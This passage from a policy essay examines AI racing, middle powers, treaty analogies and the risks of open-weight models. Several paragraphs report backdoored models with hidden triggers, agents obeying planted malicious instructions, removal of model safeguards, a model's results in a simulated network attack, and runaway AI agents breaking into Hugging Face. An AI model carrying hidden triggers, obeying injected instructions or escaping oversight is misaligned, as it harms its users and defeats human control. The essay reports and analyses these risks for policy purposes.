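perplexity = e<sup>−(average of ln *p*)</sup>

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and one that always gave it 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. Anthropic's Kaplan replied that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a company could stop improving its model's predictions and put all its effort into reinforcement learning.

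Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Their proposal would also let followers catch up while the leaders stayed at the limit. The longer the limit held, the more developers there would be at the frontier, and any of them could be the first to break it.

### Whether a secure lead buys time for safety

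Many people in Washington and at the leading companies argue that the United States needs a large lead so that it can be careful. Anthropic holds that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, also thinks the American advantage is already large enough to allow reasonable precautions, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and Mowshowitz agrees.

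OpenAI's history offers some support for the idea that companies with a lead use it to work on safety. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, when it had no close competitor, and released it in March 2023 after about six months of safety work. By May 2024 Google and Anthropic were close behind, and OpenAI tested GPT-4o for only a week. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o was a smaller advance than GPT-4, so it may have needed less testing, and OpenAI had changed in other ways.

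However, a national lead doesn't put a company ahead of its domestic rivals. The best Chinese models were seven months behind on average from 2023 to 2025, but American companies still hurried because their nearest rivals were American. Slowing China down would not have given OpenAI more time against Google. Only a government can use a national lead to slow down, by imposing the same delay on all its companies. Washington did a little of this in 2026, when it gave itself exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before public release, but its September accord with the companies was voluntary.

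Building a lead to make the race safer can also speed it up. Amodei (2026) accepts this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His "Race to the Top" strategy is to adopt good safety practices so that rivals must copy them to attract staff and customers. He writes that this works best for the leading company, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that it could set a good example from second place.

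Anthropic's six-week delay is a rare chance to see what a leader does with its lead. On Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the leader, so six weeks is nearly half that lag. But Anthropic delayed even though OpenAI was a closer rival. Its critics would say six weeks is very little for a company that believes it is close to automating its own research. Amodei has said the delay could last longer if safety work hasn't gone well enough by January.

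A pause uses up a lead more slowly when followers rely more on the leader. *America First*, a newsletter essay, argues that if Chinese developers progress largely by learning from American models, the United States could slow both countries by slowing itself. Suppose a follower is four months behind and the leader pauses for six weeks, or about 1.4 months. A fully independent follower would end up 2.6 months behind. If half of its progress depended on new American models and that half stopped at once, it would end up 3.3 months behind. In practice, the follower could still learn from older American models, so the gap would probably be closer to 2.6 months.

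The essay describes its evidence as thin, and nobody has measured this dependence well. The argument is also weaker for long pauses. Chinese developers have their own researchers and have invented methods that American companies use, so a leader that stopped for a year would probably lose its lead.

### Fewer contenders and fewer checks

A secure lead has another drawback, which mainly affects countries without one. Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that the danger to other countries may grow if AI goes well for those who build it. American voters can tax AI companies, regulate them or stop them altogether, but the 193 countries without a frontier developer can't.

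The limited release of Mythos Preview was a precaution, but it also concentrated power. The first partners included no companies or governments outside the United States, and when Anthropic wanted to add some, the US government intervened. A few American companies had a two-month head start with the best model. They reportedly used the model to repair their own software, but Leicht also cites early reports that the National Security Agency may have used it for attacks while its adversaries had no access. The same head start in trading or industrial research could make a few companies very rich at others' expense.

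A second strong supplier would limit this power. K3 gave foreign buyers a cheaper alternative, so a leader who charges too much or imposes harsh conditions now has more to lose. A competitor can have this effect without being at the frontier if it is good enough for most customers. But K3 doesn't give anyone a say in what American or Chinese companies do next, and it would be little help against an opponent with a much better model.

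Leicht doesn't conclude that every middle power should build its own model, because he thinks most would fail and their governments would then protect weak national developers by keeping out better foreign AI. His worry about concentrated power is a reason for middle powers to seek more bargaining power, which a mediocre national model may not provide.

More contenders also spread power without necessarily making it accountable. A third government with a frontier model could restrain the first two or use the model against its own citizens. A country with no model is better off with three powerful suppliers than with one if they compete for its business, but not if they agree on how to treat it.

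### What more frontier states would do to an agreement

An agreement to limit AI would at first need mainly the United States and China. Each new frontier state would add another government that has to consent and more data centres for inspectors to watch. The first members would also have to consider whether the newcomer might break the limit while they kept to it.

A state can become necessary to an agreement well before it can build good models. If the agreement limits large training runs, it has to cover every cluster that could perform one. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes roughly 37,000 H100 chips three months at 35% utilisation. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, about 1,000 chips could reach the same capability in two years. Dozens of states and many companies could buy that many. National AI programmes make this problem arrive sooner, but falling costs would create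 it anyway.

Middle powers could also make an agreement easier to reach. They face many of the same risks as the leaders and have less to gain from a race. Some could help enforce a limit by withholding supplies. The Netherlands could refuse chipmaking machines, South Korea memory, and Taiwan chips to anyone who rejected inspections. This influence doesn't depend on having a frontier model, and a country racing for the lead would be a less credible mediator.

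The usual comparison is with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. It recognised as nuclear powers the five states that had exploded a device before 1967. Other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, they could have peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Almost every state has joined. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are nine today. The treaty isn't the only reason, since many states were protected by an ally with nuclear weapons.

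Ireland, a small country, started the process that led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It began pressing for an agreement at the United Nations in 1958, and the General Assembly adopted its resolution unanimously in 1961. But the treaty came about because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted it. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and none of the nine nuclear powers has joined. Middle powers can apparently draft an agreement and bring other states into it, but they can't make the leading powers accept one.

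The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that an agreement can have many members if most of them are giving up something they don't yet have. This is a reason to negotiate on AI before more states have frontier developers. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, though, and all three developed nuclear weapons. The treaty has also caused resentment because the five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons. China's leaders have warned against "new historical injustices" in AI, so they would probably reject any deal that kept China in second place.

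The treaty fails as a model for AI in several ways. Nuclear inspectors count plutonium and enriched uranium, which are hard to make and impossible to copy, whereas anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them in minutes. Inspectors could count chips instead, but ordinary businesses own millions of them. The treaty could roughly separate nuclear power stations from bombs, but the same AI model may design both medicines and weapons. A useful limit on AI would also need revising at least every year, unlike the treaty's 1967 dividing line, which has never had to move.

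Other states would also have less warning if a member left an AI agreement. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006. A state that left an AI agreement with its data centres intact could begin a forbidden training run the same day and have a new model within months.

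## What open weights change

A state that can't train a good model can download one. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best American model, and anyone with enough chips could run it. A count of frontier developers leaves out the much larger group of governments, companies and criminals who have something nearly as good. Open weights affect both how hard developers race and who can do serious damage with AI.

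### Fewer entrants and more pressure at the front

A free open-weight model can replace a national programme. For a ministry that wants AI to summarise files and answer citizens' questions, a good model available now is more useful than a home-grown one that may arrive in two years. A government that drops its programme removes a possible competitor, which should lower racing pressure. The reduction is small for now, because in formal models of the race only a competitor near the front puts pressure on the leaders, and no programme outside the United States and China has come near the front. It would be larger if open weights led a group of rich allies not to start a project on the scale Leicht describes.

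A government can also build a national model from open weights, which saves it the expensive first stage of training. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that Singapore's national AI programme decided to build its flagship language model on Alibaba's Qwen3. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (consensusdrift) reports that six other sovereign projects, including Danish, Bulgarian and Polish ones, started wholly or partly from models by France's Mistral. Projects like these adapt a model to a local language and don't compete for the lead, so they hardly affect racing pressure. A richer newcomer could increase that pressure by taking the best open base model and training it further with large-scale reinforcement learning. It would start only months behind the leaders, but it would still need chips and researchers comparable to theirs.

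Open weights affect the leaders' revenue more directly. In July, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Mozilla's Raffi Krikorian told Axios that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less. One investor expected open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' requests, and OpenAI or Anthropic the other 5%.

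OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around, and it ranks models by tokens used rather than money spent, so its ranking is a poor guide to what large companies buy under contract. The success of Claude Code shows that open models haven't stopped the leading labs from growing, though they may have limited what those labs can charge for simple work.

Losing that work could slow the race, because the leader would have less money for chips. It could also make the leader hurry, since customers pay extra only for what free models can't do. If a free equivalent of a new model will appear on a fixed date eight months away, six more weeks of testing use up about a sixth of the time in which the leader can charge a premium, or about a third if the date is four months away. The leader loses less by delaying if followers need the released model to learn from, because they then start later too.

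Open releases may also weaken the leaders' safety promises. OpenAI may relax its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system with weaker safeguards, and the safeguards on an open-weight system are almost unavoidably weaker because users can remove them.

Open weights probably reduce the number of states that try to enter while raising the pressure on the leading developers. Nobody has measured either effect, but the second looks larger at present because the leaders have more to fear from a cheap model three months behind than from a national programme a year behind.

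### Half of Korea's new models

South Korea is a good test case for the first effect because its government pays for national models while its developers are free to download foreign ones. Choi Seong-jin, a business professor at Hanyang University, counted 1,845 models that Korea-linked accounts had adapted from existing ones and published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026 (Moon, 2026, *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models*). Of these, 49.3% started from a Chinese model, 35.9% from an American one and 14.9% from a Korean one. In 2023, the American share was 79.5% and the Chinese share was 1.2%. The Chinese share had risen to 22% in 2025.

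Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for 864 of the models, compared with 171 for LG's Exaone, the most popular Korean base. Qwen accounted for about 95% of the models with a Chinese base, so the Korean developers who built them depend largely on Alibaba's decisions rather than on Chinese AI in general.

The study covers adaptations, not models that Koreans trained from scratch. It gives a student's weekend experiment the same weight as a bank's customer-service system, and it misses companies that adapt a model without publishing the result. Still, the change since 2023 is too large for these problems to explain. Moon adds that some Korean companies mainly use Chinese models for high-traffic services, where running costs matter most.

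Many Korean developers now use open-weight models such as Qwen instead of Korean ones, but the government still pays for Korean models to be developed. It has spent about 200 billion won ($151 million) on its contest for a national model, and it removed Naver Cloud from the contest for using a Qwen component. Meanwhile, hundreds of developers outside the contest were choosing Qwen.

### Dependence and hidden behaviour

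CFG's *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* warns that Europe would replace one dependency with another if it adopted Chinese open models uncritically. That is true of future versions, which Alibaba could stop publishing at any time. But depending on a supplier for upgrades is easier to live with than depending on it for today's service. Alibaba can't withdraw a copy that a Danish hospital runs on its own servers, whereas Washington was able to switch off Fable and did so.

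A customer can lose an open-weight model as suddenly as a closed one if a foreign company runs the servers. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Huawei has offered DeepSeek's models through its cloud service in South Africa and other African countries. A customer there could suddenly lose the model unless it had a copy of the weights and somewhere else to run them.

A developer could also hide unwanted behaviour in the weights. For example, a model might write faulty code only when a prompt mentioned a particular ministry. Reading the weights wouldn't reveal this, because they are only numbers, so testers would have to guess the trigger. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic showed this was possible by training models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

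That experiment doesn't show that any Chinese developer has done the same. The closest evidence is from the security company CrowdStrike, which reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write seriously flawed code when a prompt mentioned subjects sensitive in China, such as Tibet. This may have been an accidental result of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, but the flawed code would be about as risky for a Tibetan organisation using it either way.

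Ordinary weaknesses are easier to find. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those running leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. The US commerce secretary celebrated American dominance in a statement released with the results, so the agency had an incentive to please the administration.

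But in July 2026, CAISI found that none of the publicly known attacks of this kind succeeded against GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese developer, Z.ai. The model resisted new attacks less well than closed American models did. Poor security therefore isn't inherent to Chinese models, and a government that wants to use one can test its security. A well-hidden trigger is much harder to rule out, which is a good reason to keep foreign weights out of the most sensitive systems.

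### Whether developers will keep releasing weights

Publishing the weights of an expensive model is not an obvious way to make money. Alibaba hopes that people who use Qwen will also rent its cloud servers. DeepSeek and Z.ai have no large cloud business and have to earn money in other ways, such as helping customers install their models. Meinhardt and colleagues consider the long-term prospects of these strategies uncertain.

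American developers have already pulled back from releasing open weights. Meta's Llama models once led the field, but consensusdrift quotes an assessment that one of Meta's newer models is "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form.

In China, the government will have a large say in whether models stay open. In July, President Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. But Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that openness was the first of four points in the speech, and the second was a call for security and control. That month, Reuters reported that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026).

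On October 16 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The official text, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until November 15. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register any transfer of a listed technology in advance. Technology already made public through an open release or a research paper is exempt.

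The commerce ministry said other open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, approved almost as soon as the developer files (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*). Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through apps, websites and APIs. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would need a licence, though the ministry promised easier treatment for Chinese companies using their own foreign servers.

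China's draft export controls would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) discusses these rules alongside Z.ai's latest model, GLM-5.3, which is unusually good at hacking and which anyone can already download. The draft's exemption for public technology would seem to protect GLM-5.3, but a successor might need permission.

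So far the rules have not stopped any company. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and foreign licensing by October 22. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the draft as a sign that Beijing could stop the outflow, not that it is doing so. That seems right, because officials who grant licences automatically today can delay them after a serious incident.

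If open-weight releases stopped, existing copies would keep working but fall further behind with every new closed model. Governments that had relied on free upgrades would then have to buy access from the leaders or train their own models. China could therefore bring new entrants into the race by closing its models.

### Why a release is permanent

A model's weights are a computer file. Once thousands of people have downloaded it, the developer can ask them to delete their copies but can't check or enforce this. A carmaker can recall its cars because it knows roughly who bought them and the owners can't copy them for free.

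A closed model has two kinds of safeguards. Some operate outside the model, such as filters on the developer's servers that block dangerous requests and staff who close suspicious accounts. These don't come with a downloaded model, and a user who runs the weights at home has no reason to build them. The other kind is refusal training, which changes the weights so that the model declines harmful requests. This does come with the download, but a user can change the weights again and undo the refusals with far less work than it took to train the model.

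People often remove the safeguards from open-weight models. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025), MIT researcher Casper found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had explicitly altered to lack safeguards. Casper also describes open image models as the preferred tool of offenders who make child sexual abuse images, because offenders can run them offline, where nobody moderates the results.

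Developers can make safeguards harder to remove by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so the model has less harmful knowledge to reveal. According to Casper, carefully selecting training data makes a model roughly ten times as resistant to tampering. But current techniques withstand at most a few hundred steps of hostile retraining, a tiny amount of work compared with the original training. Leaving out dangerous material probably suits biology better than hacking, since much of what a model needs to attack software also makes it a good programmer.

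Removing safeguards can also damage a model. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point notes that the result is uncertain for the largest models, whose performance often suffers. The risk of damage gives some protection against careless amateurs, but a skilled group can test several versions and keep the best.

### What Kimi K3 did in a simulated attack

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested whether Kimi K3 could attack a simulated company network on its own. The network had about 20 machines, and the full attack required 32 steps that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete. Each attempt began with the model already inside the network.

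*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of a multi-step cyberattack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking, had reached step 11. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the tasks.

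With one success in ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 45%. The simulation was also easier to attack than many real networks, because it had no human defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route to the target that its designers had deliberately included. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Many schools, clinics and town councils have small, weakly defended networks.

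An attacker can also try more than once. If the true success rate were 10%, ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, although on a real network the early failures might expose the attacker.

The comparison with American models understates how much K3 matters for crime, because the American models ran without their outer safeguards, as in CAISI's test of GLM-5.2. A criminal with an ordinary Claude or ChatGPT account would face those safeguards, but could download K3 and remove the few it has. K3 may therefore be more useful to an attacker than a more capable closed model. People do sometimes get past closed models' safeguards, though, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable in June.

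### How soon dangerous skills spread

K3 was better at hacking than earlier open models, but it was part of a steady spread of such skills. Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones at hacking.

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Level it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
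| UK AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, several cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, combined cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |

The UK figures come from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found lags of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. UK AISI treats its network result as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has only a few simulated networks. It also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the real lag may be slightly shorter.

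Epoch AI's estimate of the lag, published on October 16, is longer than most of the UK estimates. This suggests that open models are further behind at hacking than in general ability, where their average lag is four months. It doesn't prove that the gap widened in the autumn, because Epoch used a different set of tests.

Lower prices make open-weight models' lag less of an obstacle for attackers. UK AISI calculated that one attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek didn't get as far, but about 70 attempts with it cost the same as one with Claude.

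The hardware is a bigger obstacle, at least for individuals. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). At half a byte each, a common compressed format, they take up 1.4 terabytes. The best gaming graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so K3 would need more than 40 cards just to hold the weights. An organised criminal group could rent a suitable server instead.

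Smaller models reach the same level later. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year or less. It hadn't published a newer estimate by late October 2026, and the figure may have changed, since frontier models have become much better at long tasks that strain a small machine. Matching a frontier model on benchmarks also doesn't guarantee that a small model is as capable of carrying out attacks. But if the pattern still roughly holds, a skill that first appears in a closed model in January can be available on rented servers by summer and on home computers the following winter.

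### Using the delay to prepare

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this delay an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that training the best model costs more every year, while reaching any fixed level of ability costs less. Limits on large clusters of chips might therefore slow the frontier, but they can't permanently keep a particular skill, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid, out of reach. Within a few years, preventing access to that skill would require the authorities to monitor everyone with a good gaming computer.

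Toner compares this to an imaginary world in which bombs need less and less uranium. At first, inspectors would only have to watch mines and enrichment plants. But ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, so they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large garden, which would be both oppressive and useless.

Her alternative is to spend the months when only a few developers have a skill on preparing for the day when everyone has it. For hacking, this could mean repairing old software, helping power and water companies improve their security, and planning how to recover from a large attack. For biology, it could mean screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines that work against many viruses, and storing protective equipment.

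Jamie Bernardi and colleagues had made a related argument in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They sort such measures into those that avoid the harmful use, those that defend against it while it is happening, and those that remedy the damage afterwards. A hospital that disconnects an old server from the internet, installs software that detects intruders, and keeps offline copies of its patient records has done all three. Combining them is useful because the later measures still work when the earlier ones fail.

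UK AISI gave open and closed models the same 32 steps on a simulated network, so the results can be used to measure how long the buffer between closed and open models lasts. It reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32.

| Result on the network | Closed model | Open-weight model | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 11 steps on average | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | just under 7 months |
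| At least one complete attack | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | under 4 months |

The second row is more worrying, but it is also less certain because K3 succeeded only once. A stricter test would be whether an open model can finish as reliably as the best closed ones, which K3 was far from doing.

Even seven months is short for a large organisation. Suppose a water company needs nine months to replace its control software. If it starts when a closed model first shows the dangerous skill, and an open model follows seven months later, the company is exposed for two months. If a good forecast had let it start three months earlier, it would have finished a month before the open model arrived. Toner recommends better forecasts and modest delays in releasing weights, since each makes the buffer longer.

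For individual software flaws, the time can be much shorter. In late October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A defence that depends on everyone updating within a few weeks is no longer safe, regardless of the average lag between models.

The buffer also helps only those who can use it. Anthropic's first partners for Mythos Preview, which were American, had the best available tool for finding flaws in their own systems, while a Korean hospital or a Danish power company had only a warning. Some of the benefit spread, because when an American company fixes a flaw in a widely used program, it fixes it for everyone. But most countries had to rely on repairs made by others, and their own specialised systems got no such attention.

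Toner thinks adaptation could fail if AI improves so fast that several new dangers arrive within a few years, or if old systems prove too hard to fix. Attackers could then cause great damage. Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people. A model that escapes human control is a different problem, and society has little experience of adapting to it.

### Whether openness is worth the risk

Supporters of open weights argue that they allow scrutiny. Outside researchers can examine an open model's inner workings, repeat an experiment years later and test the model without the developer's permission. UK AISI relies on open weights for some of its own safety research. However, flaws found this way are harder to fix than flaws in ordinary open-source software, whose users can install a corrected version. When a researcher finds that a model helps with attacks, its maker can publish a safer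 version, but attackers will keep the old one.

Open models also help defenders. In July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's runaway agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help to stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Each point holds for some organisations, since a technology company with good engineers may gain more from a free model than it loses, while a town council with no one to run the model mainly faces new attackers.

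A good free model also limits the concentration of power by giving everyone else an alternative to the closed developers. For latecomers, this is the best reason for openness, though users of open weights still need chips and have no say in what the makers train next.

People who want limits on open weights point out that a developer can always release a closed model later, but can't undo a release that turns out to be a mistake. Opponents usually reply that someone else will soon publish a similar model. That weakens the case for permanent secrecy, but not for delay, because a few extra months of preparation are valuable even if the capability eventually spreads.

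A more practical objection is that American limits would not bind Chinese developers. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that policies holding back American open-weight developers would be the greatest single threat to American leadership in AI. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants Washington to make safer open models a national priority because the world will otherwise use Chinese ones. If people are going to download a model anyway, it is better that they choose one whose makers left out the most dangerous material. But criminals could still choose a Chinese model, so this policy would do more to protect ordinary users than to stop determined attackers.

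*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a compromise in which developers release models in tiers, with the degree of openness depending on a careful assessment of the risk. A developer might publish a model that is no better at hacking than those already freely available, but give a more capable one first to security researchers and companies that run essential services. Tiered release makes more sense than a general rule for or against openness, because the danger comes from particular skills. It would work only if Chinese developers took part, because they now publish most of the best open models.

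### What governments have proposed

By late 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing had banned open weights. In August, Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that American open-weight models were exempt from the White House's voluntary safety review of new frontier models. The government had no plans to publish the review's rules. The exemption is odd because an open model, unlike a closed one, cannot be withdrawn after release.

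Industry has lobbied against restrictions on open weights. A July 24 letter hosted by Microsoft (2026) describes open weights as part of the foundation for American leadership because they let people control the technology they use. Its signatories ask policymakers to avoid premature limits. More than 270 organisations had signed by August 3, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). Many companies benefit from cheap models, so the number of signatories shows broad commercial interest rather than agreement about the risks.

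Proposals from outside the government include both encouraging and restricting open weights. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) calls for legal protection, or a "safe harbor", to encourage American developers to publish weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. A government would have to act before publication or restrict the chips needed to run the largest models.

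A US rule requiring permission to publish weights might also face a constitutional challenge, because courts are very suspicious of laws that require government approval before speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but still advises lawmakers to build free-speech protections into any licensing system.

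The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, treats very powerful open models differently from ordinary ones. It frees open-source developers from some paperwork unless their model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers of models with systemic risk have to assess and reduce serious dangers and report incidents. The EU can fine a company that ignores these duties, but a fine won't remove copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.
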